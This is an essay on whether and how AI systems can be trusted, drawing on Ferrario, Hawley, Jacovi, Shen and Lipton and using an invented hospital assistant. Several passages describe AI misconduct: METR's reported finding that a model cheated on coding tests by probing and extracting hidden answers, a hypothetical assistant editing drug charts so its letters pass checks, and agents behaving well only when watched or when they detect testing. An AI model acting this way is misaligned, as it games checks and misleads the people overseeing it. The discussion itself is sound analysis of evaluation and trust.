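Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, uses a similar idea to reassess the dispute. He points out that philosophers haven't agreed on what trust between people is. Rational accounts don't easily explain how a child trusts a parent without weighing evidence, and accounts based on motives don't easily explain how professionals trust each other's competence. He argues that anyone who applies one of these accounts to machines needs to justify choosing it. That includes both Ryan and those who think AI can be trusted.

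Ferrario starts from reliance, which everyone agrees people can have on machines, and asks what we want from it. In his example, Bob is a lung specialist who uses an AI system to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. Bob's reliance is *appropriate* if he follows the system when it is right and his own judgement when it is wrong. Suppose he manages this, but only by rereading the documentation, interrupting colleagues for second opinions, and having an engineer build him a special interface. His colleagues do equally well with far less effort. Bob's reliance is then appropriate but not *efficient*, and Ferrario says this is what it means to have low trust in the system.

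On this account, trust is a property of reliance that comes in degrees. It rises as the trustor monitors less and as she expects to gain more. The second idea comes from earlier work by Michele Loi, Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò. Suppose a correct draft saves the doctor 10 minutes and a wrong one loses her 60. If she is 95% confident in each draft, she expects to gain 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 60 = 6.5 minutes. At 99%, she expects to gain 9.3. Her trust has grown even if the hospital requires the same checks as before.

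Finally, reliance should be *calibrated*, which means that people rely on the system because of its actual capabilities. Ferrario defines trustworthiness as the capability that gives people reasons to rely on a system with high levels of trust. One advantage of his approach is that researchers can test parts of it. For instance, they could give some doctors a version of the system that explains its predictions and see whether those doctors check it less over time without making more mistakes.

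But the approach has some odd results. If all reliance involves some trust, then even the customers in Baier's poisoned shop trust it a little. If a correct draft saved 20 minutes instead of 10, the doctor's trust would go up, even though her opinion of the assistant hadn't changed. And a doctor who skips her checks because she is exhausted seems to trust the assistant more than a rested one does. Ferrario can say that her reliance is badly calibrated, but it is more natural to say that she is tired. He acknowledges that some people won't accept trust as a property of reliance, and that nobody has yet tested the mathematical model systematically.

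### What people mean when they say they trust AI

Everett and colleagues suggest that people outside philosophy don't always use "trust" to mean "reliance". If they did, the philosophers' disagreement would matter less. Someone who says she trusts an AI tool may mean that it performs well, that she could rely on it in an uncertain situation, that it is sincere or good in some way, or just that she uses it and it influences what she does. Everett and colleagues cite one study, not yet peer-reviewed, in which participants said that "I trust the AI" sounded natural, unlike "I trust the moon" or "I trust the number five". The study also suggests that people think of AI as capable of good intentions.

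This doesn't refute Ryan, who objects to this tendency to treat machines as human. It is also hard to learn much from which sentences sound natural because, as Zanotti and colleagues note, it makes sense to say that you trust your scale or rely on your cardiologist.

Everett and colleagues organise the research around six principles:

- People infer whether an AI system is trustworthy, often from very little information, so engineers can't program trust into it.
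- Trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour are distinct.
- Trust in AI is about morality as well as performance.
- People trust some AI systems more than others.
- Different people trust the same system to different degrees.
- How far someone trusts a system may depend on what she wants from the interaction.

The principle about morality is the most relevant to Ryan's argument. Performance matters, since people quickly lose trust in an algorithm that makes mistakes, especially on tasks they consider easy. But people also strongly distrust autonomous weapons, largely because they see them as less moral than soldiers, even though the weapons could be more efficient. Everett and colleagues describe a kind of "moral trust" that depends on whether a system seems ethical and sincere. People can place this trust in a system that has no morals, as long as they judge it as though it did.

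So when a company advertises its AI as trustworthy, some customers may think it is describing the AI's character. This gives some support to the worry about misleading people, but not to the further claim that developers will escape blame.

The measurements behind this research are fairly rough. Some questionnaires ask both whether people trust a system and whether they think it is reliable, which makes the two hard to separate. Some experiments adapt a game in which one player sends money to another, who decides how much to return. When an AI is the second player, the results are hard to interpret because an AI system is unlikely to value money as a person does.

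### Systems that act more like agents

Ryan limits his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, because he considered more general AI speculative in 2020. The hospital's assistant is harder to classify because it reads records, writes letters and sends messages, and staff could ask it to do things that nobody planned for. Ryan's description of a machine's emotional reactions as pre-defined and programmed also no longer fits, since a language model learns from text to produce sympathetic sentences that nobody wrote in advance. This doesn't show that the model feels sympathy, so the affective argument still stands for anyone who thinks that trust requires feeling.

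The normative argument may be more open to challenge. Ryan discusses an example from the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagines asking a robot chauffeur to drive through a red light because his wife urgently needs to get to hospital. The robot refuses and won't let him take over. Tavani feels let down, but he thinks it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, since its programming left it no freedom to do anything else. That excuse would be less convincing for a more sophisticated chauffeur that could weigh the emergency against the danger to other drivers and explain its decision.

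Even so, it is unclear what blaming the chauffeur would achieve. When we blame people, they can accept the criticism, make amends, or pay compensation. An AI system can produce an apology and its developers can retrain it, but any compensation for Tavani's wife would have to come from a person or company.

Few of these philosophers rule out trustworthy machines forever. Margit Sutrop, another critic whom Freiman reviews, accepts that people could trust a human-like AI directly. Zanotti and colleagues say that a system with consciousness, intentions and free will would arguably be trustworthy or untrustworthy in the ordinary sense, but they consider such systems speculative and leave them aside.

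The sexist employer, who behaves well because he fears sanctions, may be a more useful example for thinking about AI agents than the debate over goodwill. An AI agent might likewise behave well only when there are signs that someone is watching. The hospital would badly want to know whether its assistant does this before letting it send messages unsupervised, and could investigate without deciding whether the assistant has real motives.

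### What the dispute changes in practice

Much of the dispute is about words. If "trustworthy" means only that a system would do what people trust it to do, then Ryan can accept that the assistant might qualify but prefer to call it "reliable". The pharmacist would check its drafts against the same drug charts whichever word is used.

The choice of word matters more when something goes wrong. Suppose the assistant sends a patient's psychiatric history to a physiotherapist. On Ryan's view, the assistant hasn't betrayed the patient, so the patient should ask which people did. The company may have sold a system it knew could leak. The hospital may have let the assistant send messages without approval, or a doctor may have approved this one without reading it. Simion and Kelp would add that the assistant failed to meet its obligations, and Zanotti and colleagues that it was untrustworthy. Neither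 claim excuses the company, the hospital or the doctor, so both replies to Ryan are compatible with his main practical demand.

The dispute also affects who has to give assurances. If a patient asks the assistant to keep something out of her letter and it answers "I promise", she may take this as seriously as a promise from a nurse. But if the detail appears in the letter anyway, complaining to the assistant won't help her. She needs a promise from someone who will have to answer for breaking it, so deciding what a developer owes her partly means deciding which promises it should make. "We will make sure that the assistant sends your records only to people involved in your care, and we will compensate you if it doesn't" tells her who is responsible, whereas "Our assistant is trustworthy with your records" doesn't.

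## The view that trust is always in a stated commitment

Katherine Hawley proposed in 2014 that trust depends on whether the trustee has a commitment to do something, not on whether the trustee wishes you well. A patient who wants a promise from the company, and not from the assistant, is thinking about trust in a similar way. AI researchers have since adopted Hawley's idea and added that people should say what the commitment is before they argue about whether a system deserves trust.

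### Lunch with and without a commitment

Hawley's best-known example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, is about a colleague who always brings too much lunch to work because he misjudges quantities. You eat what he leaves. You rely on him for food, but if he finishes it all one day, you can't complain. Now suppose that you and he often eat together. He describes his plans for tomorrow's lunch, and you say how much you're looking forward to it. If he then brings nothing and you go hungry, it seems reasonable to feel betrayed and expect an apology, at least if the conversation amounted to a commitment. He may like you equally in both cases, so goodwill can't explain the difference.

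For Hawley, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. To distrust them is to believe that they have the commitment but not rely on them to meet it. Distrust was central to her argument. According to *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, she thought that philosophers typically neglected or misunderstood it, and that their theories couldn't properly explain how it differs from trust. You don't rely on most of your colleagues to bring you lunch, but it would be odd to say that you distrust them. Hawley can explain this easily, because they never said they would bring it.

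In another of her examples, which Tallant (2017) quotes in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, two armed strangers meet in a Wild West desert where everyone knows there are no rules. One may be very confident that the other will let him live, but he can neither trust nor distrust him to do so. Shooting him would show that the other stranger has many vices, but not that he is untrustworthy.

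Hawley defines commitment broadly. A commitment can be implicit, trivial or unwelcome, and it can come with a role. You can also rely on a commitment made to someone else. If your daughter's friend promises her a lift home from a party, and you drink several glasses of wine because you are counting on that promise, you trust the friend too. Similarly, the hospital's patients have signed nothing with the company, but they are counting on what it promised the hospital.

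Tallant accepts most of this but offers a counterexample. Ethel is going on holiday, and her friend Alice promises to water her plants. Ethel turns her down because another friend, Alistair, has personal problems and would benefit from a regular errand. Ethel believes that Alice has made a commitment but isn't relying on her to keep it, so on Hawley's definition she distrusts Alice, which is plainly wrong. Tallant therefore defines distrust as declining to rely on someone because of doubts about them. Similarly, Tallant says you can trust someone you haven't called on, as long as you believe you could rely on them if you did.

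With this repair, managers who leave letters to junior doctors because writing them is good training don't thereby distrust the assistant, so the hospital can't measure distrust by counting how often staff use it. Kelsall goes further and drops reliance from the commitment account altogether, partly because he thinks it can't explain how people come to trust someone again after a betrayal.

### Trustworthy to a contract

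Alon Jacovi and his colleagues applied Hawley's idea to AI in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They call the commitment a *contract*, and an AI model is "trustworthy to" a contract if it can maintain that contract. They hold that trusting an AI model always means trusting it to maintain some contract. The contract can be implicit, but anyone who wants to discuss the trust has to make it explicit.

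This changes Hawley's account by giving the model only capabilities, whereas her trustees have commitments. The obligation belongs to the developer, and Jacovi and colleagues favour the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation. So the company makes the commitment to the hospital, and the assistant either can or can't fulfil it.

Hawley might have objected even to that. She was sceptical about trust in groups, mainly because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance doesn't apply to them (Bennett 2023, *Trusting groups*). But a patient whose records leak after a written promise seems to have the same sort of complaint as the hungry colleague.

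Making the contract explicit also clarifies what people mean when they say that they trust a model to be correct. Suppose a credit-scoring model is right half the time, no better than a coin toss, but an explanation shows that it is much more accurate for some groups of applicants than for others. A loan officer can then trust it for the groups where it is more accurate, even though its overall accuracy hasn't changed, because she now has a way to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones.

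Jacovi and colleagues also quote the researcher Hoffman on his word processor. He trusts it with simple documents, is just as confident that it will crash on long ones, and becomes wary of many of its functions after every upgrade. Whether Hoffman trusts the program depends on which contract is meant.

### Whether trust follows the facts

People can trust a good system for a bad reason. Suppose the doctors trust the assistant's medication lists because its screens look polished. Companies with large budgets tend to have both good models and good screens, so the doctors may well be right to trust the lists. But if the company kept the screens and substituted a worse model, the doctors would trust the lists as much as before. Jacovi and colleagues call such trust *unwarranted*, even if the model never fails. Trust is *warranted* when the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing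 the trustworthiness would change the trust. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving the doctors' accuracy.

The definition suggests an experiment that measures how much people trust the system, changes how good it is, and measures their trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. The hospital could record how often its doctors open the drug chart before they sign a draft. It could then switch half the doctors to a version that leaves out a medicine in one letter out of 20, and see whether they start checking more often. It could also give some doctors a better-looking screen with the same model behind it. If they then check less, their trust depends on how the screen looks.

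On this theory, there is no trust without risk, so Jacovi and colleagues criticize studies that ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task. They looked at a collection of seven datasets that researchers use to study explanations of language models' answers, and judged that only two or three involved enough effort and high enough stakes for questions about trust to be meaningful.

The hospital can't let a deliberately weakened assistant write to real patients, but if it uses invented patients and the doctors know they're invented, the doctors have nothing to lose. It could instead have a pharmacist secretly correct every letter after the doctor signs it, which would protect the patients but deceive the doctors.

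A negative result can also mislead. If the weakened version makes only one extra slip in 1,000 letters, a doctor who signs ten letters a week will encounter one about every two years, on average. Her trust might stay the same only because she hasn't had time to notice the difference. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that methods for telling warranted from unwarranted trust are underdeveloped. They also cite an experiment in which data scientists placed unwarranted trust in models despite understanding some of the mathematics.

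### The chance that a commitment will hold

Max Shen's *Trust in AI* turns trustworthiness into a probability. For Shen, a contract consists of some tasks, the data on which the system will perform them, and a rule that returns 1 if the results count as success and 0 if they don't. The trustworthiness of a system *f* to that contract is

P( S(*f*, T, D) = 1 | B )

This is the probability that the rule S returns 1 when *f* performs the tasks T on data of the kind D, given the evidence B. A task can measure any computable feature of the system's behaviour, such as how often it reveals a diagnosis. The probability is subjective, so two people with different evidence can reach different answers without either making a mistake.

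Shen calls each piece of evidence a *behaviour certificate*, which pairs an observation with a conclusion about what the system will do. Developers of early medical models often tested a model on one hospital's patients and concluded that it would work at another hospital. The observation was sound, but it supported a narrower conclusion. If the managers can draw a large sample from their own discharges, they can *estimate* how well the assistant will do by testing it on that sample. If they can't, perhaps because the ward hasn't opened yet, they have to *infer* how well it will do from tests on something similar. Shen prefers estimation where possible. Shen doesn't think trust requires interpretability, because both methods rely on evidence about behaviour.

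Suppose S returns 1 if the assistant leaves a medicine out of no more than one letter in 1,000 over the year. That rate is part of the promise. It is easy to confuse with the probability that the formula gives, which is how confident the hospital should be that the assistant will keep the promise. A company that advertises "99.9% accuracy" has stated a rate, but not how confident a customer should be that its system will achieve it.

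### How to state a target of trust

Hawley's account and Shen's formula provide most of a form the managers can fill in. Hawley requires someone who relies (the trustor) and someone with a commitment (the trustee). Shen's tasks and data become the task and the conditions. The success rule becomes a definition of failure, the failure rate the trustor will tolerate, and the period over which it is measured. The evidence is needed to judge how likely the promise is to hold, though it isn't part of what the trustee promises. All details about the hospital in this table and the calculations that follow are invented.

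| | Medication lists | Privacy | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustor | Ward doctors and their patients | Patients | The hospital's managers |
| Trustee | The company, through the assistant | The company, through the assistant | The company, through the assistant |
| Task | Carry every current medicine and dose into the draft | Leave out whatever the recipient doesn't need for the patient's care | Send nothing without a doctor's approval |
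| Conditions | Adult patients with complete records | All patients, and letters to anyone outside the hospital | All messages, including when an address fails or a doctor is slow to reply |
| Failure | A missing medicine or a wrong dose | A detail that the data protection officer would have removed | Any message without approval, even a helpful one |
| Tolerated rate | 1 letter in 1,000 | 1 letter in 2,000 | None |
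| Period | One year | One year | One year |
| Evidence | Pharmacists compare 3,000 drafts by the current version with the drug charts | The officer reads 6,000 drafts by the current version | Logs from a six-month trial in which staff plant obstacles |

The figure of 3,000 drafts comes from a short calculation. If the assistant made one slip per 1,000 letters, the chance of finding none in 3,000 would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%, so a clean result from 3,000 drafts is fairly good evidence that the true rate is lower. A clean result from 100 drafts is very weak evidence, because an assistant with that rate would produce one nine times in ten. Halving the tolerated rate doubles the number of drafts someone has to read.

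Commitments can be more detailed than these. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, gives the example of a system that must be available 99.9% of the time over any 30 days, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime, with no single interruption longer than 10 minutes. He notes that no universal standard exists for writing such commitments, so two companies can both promise "reliability" and mean different things.

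### When reliance pays

Suppose the managers judge, on the evidence, that the commitment on medication lists has a 0.95 probability of holding for the year, the one on privacy 0.98, and the one on messages 0.99. The probability that all three hold depends on whether the failures tend to coincide. If no two would ever fail in the same year, it is 1 − (0.05 + 0.02 + 0.01) = 0.92. If the commitments on privacy and messages would fail only in years when the one on medication lists also fails, it is 0.95. This might be roughly the case if a bad update were the most likely cause of every failure. If the failures are independent, the probability is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.922.

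Whether that is good enough depends on the stakes. Let G be what the hospital gains if the commitments hold and L what it loses if they don't, both compared with carrying on without the assistant. If the commitments hold with probability p, the hospital's expected gain is pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive when p is greater than L/(L + G). For the doctor who gains 10 minutes from a correct draft and loses 60 from a wrong one, the threshold is 60/70, or about 0.86. If L is 15 times G, the threshold is 15/16, or 0.9375.

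Each of the three commitments passes that threshold by itself, but together they pass only if their failures overlap a good deal. If the failures are independent, the hospital should expect to lose about a quarter of G by relying on the assistant. A committee that considered one commitment at a time could approve all three and end up with a system it should have rejected.

The hospital can use the same arithmetic to see which precautions help most. If it removes the assistant's ability to send messages, the assistant is certain to keep its commitment on messages, but the total rises only to 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931, which is still too low. If pharmacists instead check every medication list and catch every slip, the total is 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.970, although the cost of their time must be subtracted from G. The hospital could also try to limit the damage from a failure. If L is less than 11.5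 times G, relying on the assistant is worthwhile even if the failures never coincide.

Shen similarly proposes combining the scores for many narrow contracts with an analysis of risks and consequences to decide how much human involvement a system needs. The assistant might then draft letters under light supervision but send nothing by itself.

The calculation treats all failures as equally harmful, but they aren't. More seriously, the gains and losses may fall on different people. The hospital saves its doctors' time, while a patient whose blood thinner is left out of the letter bears most of the loss. If she gains almost nothing from a faster letter, her threshold is close to 1, and she has no reason to accept the hospital's. The managers therefore need to ask whose L and whose G they are using.

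### What counts as success

All of this depends on the rule that separates success from failure, and people can disagree about the rule even when they agree about what a system did. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length here means how long the task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

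METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task doesn't allow. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests for its final answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways.

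| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement of what the model can do, and the last is far outside the range in which it thinks its tasks are reliable. The model's behavior is the same in every row. Counting cheating as success changes Shen's rule from "solve the task within the limits" to "get the marks". Discarding the cheating attempts changes the set of tasks, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the conditions matter too.

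The usual method is probably right for most buyers, because a company that wants working software has no use for a program that merely found the answers. But someone who wants to know how well a model can get around restrictions might care more about the attempts that METR marks as failures.

The hospital could run into the same problem if an assistant edited the drug charts to match its letters. The assistant would pass the pharmacists' comparison every time, and the table above doesn't list this as a failure.

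### Tasks that resist specification

The managers could add a line about editing charts, but there will always be another case the commitment doesn't cover, like Baier's sealed mailboxes. Ferrario describes a related difficulty for engineers. They could in theory write a contract so detailed that only one way of building the system would satisfy it, but they would have to specify everything from the properties of the data to the choice of model, and the result would be unmanageable and too rigid to adapt. A contract that tried to cover every situation on a ward would have much the same faults.

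Some aims are also hard to define. Fairness has dozens of definitions, some of which contradict each other, and Shen accepts that a person may conclude that a model is unfair before she can say which definition it violates. Shen still thinks people should keep trying to express what they want in measurable terms. That is reasonable advice for a research field, but the managers have to make decisions in the meantime.

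They can write a commitment that covers cases they haven't foreseen. For example, "If an address fails or an instruction is unclear, leave the letter unsent and tell the ward" covers a family doctor who has retired, a pharmacy that has moved, and many obstacles that nobody has listed. Staff can test the commitment by planting a few such obstacles. The drawback is that the assistant will sometimes delay a letter when the answer was obvious.

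Hawley's broad notion of commitment also helps, because it includes unstated commitments that come with a job. A ward clerk who altered a drug chart to match a letter couldn't excuse herself by saying that nobody had told her not to. AI assistants are too new to have a role that everyone understands in this way, so for now the hospital has to write down things that it would never need to tell a clerk.

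### Different ideas of what the company promised

Users and developers may also have different commitments in mind. A patient who hears that her records are "confidential" may assume that nobody outside her care team has them, while the company storing them means that it encrypts its copies. Jacovi and colleagues urge developers to be explicit about the contracts their models maintain, because otherwise a user may rely on one that the developer never meant to uphold.

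People can still disagree after the contract is stated. In one of Shen's examples, a developer trusts a model to be accurate and fair, so the developer releases a product that acts with little supervision. A user who has seen different evidence agrees that the model is accurate but doubts that it is fair. She would like to supervise it more closely, but the product doesn't let her, so she doesn't use it.

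The company also usually writes the commitment itself. In a passage that Tallant quotes, Hawley says that trustworthy people make sure their commitments don't outstrip their actions. A company can do this by promising very little. If it commits only to "reasonable efforts", it will hardly ever break its word.

Defenders of the commitment view can reply that such a company is trustworthy only for things of little use to the hospital. The managers will see this from the gaps if they try to fill in the form before they sign. Defenders can also point out that a company can have commitments it does not want, so a supplier that handles medical records may owe patients confidentiality whatever is in its small print. But then the patients are trusting the company to keep a commitment it never stated. The demand for explicit contracts is therefore best understood as a rule for checking trust, and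 it does not follow that a company owes people only what it has written down.

### Keeping a bad commitment

A system can also keep a commitment that nobody should have made. Shen notes that nations may trust each other's nuclear weapons to work as advertised without trusting how the others will use them. Similarly, the hospital's finance office might have the assistant omit from every letter any complication that could lead to a legal claim. If the assistant always does so, it is trustworthy to that contract, just as an efficient password thief would be trustworthy on Simion and Kelp's account.

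Defenders of this view can answer that "trustworthy" is always short for "trustworthy to a contract", and that they can still call this contract disgraceful. The patients' version of the form would also look nothing like the finance office's. But the theory includes no test for which contracts are acceptable. Jacovi and colleagues turn to the European guidelines, and suggest that each of the requirements can specify a useful contract. Using lists as a source of commitments is sensible, but it brings back the problem of who wrote the list and why each item is on it.

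Some philosophers think that keeping commitments isn't enough to be trustworthy. In *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People*, Shemmer (2024) says it is an open question whether a trustee needs a particular motive or only has to keep her commitments reliably. Motives matter partly because they affect what people do when a promise becomes hard to keep. The hospital can address some of this concern under "conditions" by asking for evidence that the assistant stays within its limits even when exceeding them would get the job done faster.

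### Commitments that outlast a version

AI systems also change after people start to rely on them. Ferrario uses the term *trustworthiness profile* for the set of contracts that a system has to uphold, and he tracks the level to which the system upholds them over time. In his simplest example, the only contract is to keep accuracy at 90% or more. The level is 1 while accuracy meets that threshold, 0.5 while it is between 70% and 90%, and 0 while it is below 70%. Levels tend to fall as the world changes, and engineers restore them by retraining the model.

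Ferrario imagines two hospitals that buy copies of the same tool for finding small fractures in X-rays. One retrains its copy often, on varied and carefully chosen data. The other retrains its copy rarely and checks the results poorly. After a while the two copies can give different answers for the same patient, so evidence about one no longer supports conclusions about the other.

A profile suits the hospital better than a single contract because it can contain many commitments, each with its own tolerance, and the managers can add to it when something unforeseen goes wrong. They can also use it as a reminder to collect new evidence after each retraining.

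But Ferrario combines the levels for the separate contracts into one overall level, which has the same drawback as an average score. Two of his parcel-sorting machines count as identical because their overall levels match, even though one may be less safe than the other. He remarks that the warehouse managers find this hard to accept.

He also concludes that a system whose level falls eventually ceases to exist, and that another system takes its place. He compares this to taking apart a watch, which no longer exists even though its gears are still on the table. If the commitment belonged to the assistant, the company could therefore argue that the assistant that leaked the records wasn't the one it had made promises about. The hospital can block this argument by getting the commitment from the company itself, for every version it supplies.

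## Whether trust requires understanding how a system works

The company can promise that every version of its assistant will copy the medication list correctly, but the hospital still needs evidence that it will. The managers can watch what the assistant does with many records, or try to find out how it turns a record into a letter. Many people think that nobody should trust an AI system without understanding how it works. *Trust in AI* collects several statements of this view, including one from NIST that explainability is necessary to determine whether a system is trustworthy. Shen himself disagrees, and points out that doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work.

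### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The best-known argument for understanding comes from a mid-1990s project that used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project rejected its most accurate models, which were neural networks. These learn by adjusting many internal weights that people find hard to read. On one dataset, they scored 0.86 on a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about a patient a single weight, scored 0.77.

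The project was also testing a system that learned explicit rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a model that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have put people with asthma in danger.

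The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned that asthma was protective. They knew several ways to correct this, but they didn't know what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women, like asthma patients, had received unusually aggressive treatment, the networks might recommend sending them home too. So the researchers used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma was protective, but they could see the weight and change it.

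An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't have caught the error. The patients in the test data had received the same kind of care, so a model scored better by treating asthma as protective. The ideal test would have been to send some patients with asthma home and count the deaths, which no hospital could ethically do. The researchers got evidence from understanding the model that they couldn't have got by measuring outcomes.

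Someone who couldn't see inside the networks could still have found this error by giving a network two records that differed only in whether the patient had asthma and comparing the predicted risks. But she would have had to think of testing asthma, and then pregnancy and every other factor that might matter. Reading the rules showed the researchers a problem they weren't looking for. Their medical knowledge helped, since the rule looks wrong only to someone who knows that asthma is dangerous.

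A readable model isn't always less accurate. Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the old datasets, which described 14,199 patients by 46 features each. Their model adds up a separate risk score for each feature, plus ten terms for pairs of features. A doctor can view the whole model as 56 graphs, but nobody can display a language model this way. The model scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two less readable methods. It also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that early or aggressive care explained those patterns too.

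### Aims that nobody can score

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) traces the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between what tests measure and what people want. An employer wants hiring software to choose productive people ethically and legally, but ethics is hard to turn into a score. A police force might trust a model to forecast crime accurately, but not to account for racial bias in the data or the effects of sending more officers to the same neighbourhoods.

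Understanding can also help people contest a decision. Lipton thinks an explanation helps with this only if it contains claims that someone could show to be false and there is a way to change the decision when they are. Telling a patient that an AI assistant considered their whole record gives them nothing to dispute, but if they are told that it halved their dose because of Tuesday's kidney test, they can ask whether the laboratory mixed up two samples.

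### Explanation as evidence and explanation as a right

If a hospital wants explanations as evidence, they are useful only if they help it predict what its AI assistant will do, and better evidence could replace them. But a hospital may owe a patient an explanation even when its system makes no mistakes. If an AI system denied her request for care at home, she couldn't learn the reason from evidence that the system is accurate.

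The law already requires some explanations. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act makes lenders identify the main factors behind a refusal. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it did, in a case about a customer in Austria who couldn't get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The company must explain, in terms the customer can understand, how it actually used their data, and a complex formula isn't enough.

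The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people harmed in certain ways by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems. They can ask the organisation that used the system what part it played and what the main elements of the decision were. This covers some cases in which a person made the final decision. But the EU is still phasing in its rules for high-risk systems, so for now people depend mostly on the GDPR.

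The law sometimes requires an explanation, even if trust never does. An explanation that satisfies a court may do little to show that the system is safe, and it might reveal someone else's personal data.

### The argument from behaviour

Lipton asks what people mean when they say that trust requires interpretability. If trust is just confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model deserves it and interpretability serves no purpose. But people may mean that they feel more at ease with a model they understand, or that they are comfortable handing over control to it. Whether to hand over control depends on which mistakes the model makes. If a hospital uses an AI assistant to draft letters, it loses nothing by letting the assistant work alone when the assistant makes mistakes only where doctors would too, but supervision helps if a doctor would easily avoid those mistakes.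 The hospital could find out which is true by having doctors draft the same letters, without looking inside the assistant.

The AI researchers who introduced contracts accept both reasoning and behaviour as grounds for warranted trust. For trust based on reasoning, they require that the user understand how the system actually reasons and that this reasoning match what she already considers good reasoning. Both conditions could hold for a pharmacist using a short list of dosing rules. But a patient who doesn't know how kidney function affects a dose has nothing to compare the rules with, even if they are simple.

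Shen goes further and argues that behaviour is what matters. He ranks the kinds of access people can have to a model. This report adds the hospital examples.

| Level | Access | What the person can find out | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Doesn't know that the model exists | Nothing | A patient who doesn't know that software drafted her letter |
| 1 | Knows about the model but can run it only in a limited way, if at all | What its inputs and outputs look like | A patient who knows, and has read the letter |
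| 2 | Can run the model at will but can't see inside | How it performs on any task and data | A tester with unlimited use of the assistant |
| 3 | Can run the model at will and understand its workings | What it has learned and how it decides | A researcher who can interpret the model |

Someone on level 2 can collect evidence about any task. In Shen's view, that evidence is enough to judge whether a system will keep a contract, so interpretability isn't necessary. He argues that it usually isn't sufficient either, because reasoning about what a complicated program will do is a poor substitute for running it. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned people about bugs in a program he had proved correct but hadn't tried. Similarly, new drugs need trials even when the theory behind them is convincing.

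Shen does think interpretability is good at revealing faults. Researchers found that one image classifier relied partly on spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. Anyone who knows this can predict, without collecting any pictures, that it will struggle with sauce when there is no spoon. Using interpretability to show that a model works well is much harder, because dozens of reassuring discoveries about its reasoning could still miss an important fault. The pneumonia project fits this pattern, since reading the rules gave the researchers a reason to reject a model rather than trust one.

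Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, also argues that trust doesn't require transparency. Suppose an opaque military system does what its designers intended in test after test, and holds back whenever a target is unclear. Wood thinks we could reasonably judge it capable, reliable and even, in a loose sense, ethical, just as we trust other people without seeing into their minds. He adds that dog owners often trust their dogs more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about dog behavior. But that example shows only that familiarity produces trust, not that the trust is justified, since many people have trusted dogs that later bit someone.

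### What the argument takes for granted

Shen claims in his subtitle that running a black box is both "necessary and sufficient" for trust. He is more cautious in the text, where he grants that people can sometimes judge a simple model from its workings alone, and that running a black box enough to trust it may take enormous effort.

Shen's argument also requires someone who can run the system at will. The hospital's assistant runs on the company's servers, and the company may limit how often the hospital can use it or forbid stress tests. Shen puts a researcher who uses a closed model through a rate-limited web app on level 1, so by his standard many customers don't have enough access to judge the systems they buy.

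Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing, even with unlimited access. The hospital would need three million clean drafts to rule out a fault that affects one letter in a million as confidently as 3,000 clean drafts rule out one that affects one in 1,000, and someone would have to check them all.

The argument also depends on the system behaving the same way in tests and in use. Shen treats an AI system as a fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input, with any randomness counted as part of the input. That is reasonable for a credit-scoring model, but a fixed function can still treat real patients differently from invented ones. If something in a record shows that the patient is invented, the input is different, so the assistant could consistently behave well in tests and badly on the ward. This is a practical concern because some models can detect when they are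 being tested.

Shen is right that the hospital wouldn't need to look inside the assistant if it could test the assistant on every case that will ever come up. The hospital can come fairly close to this for drafting, because next year's discharges will probably look much like this year's. It can't come close for messages, because the assistant has to deal with replies, failed addresses and requests that nobody planned for, so evidence about how the assistant makes decisions would be more valuable there.

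### Reliability without looking inside

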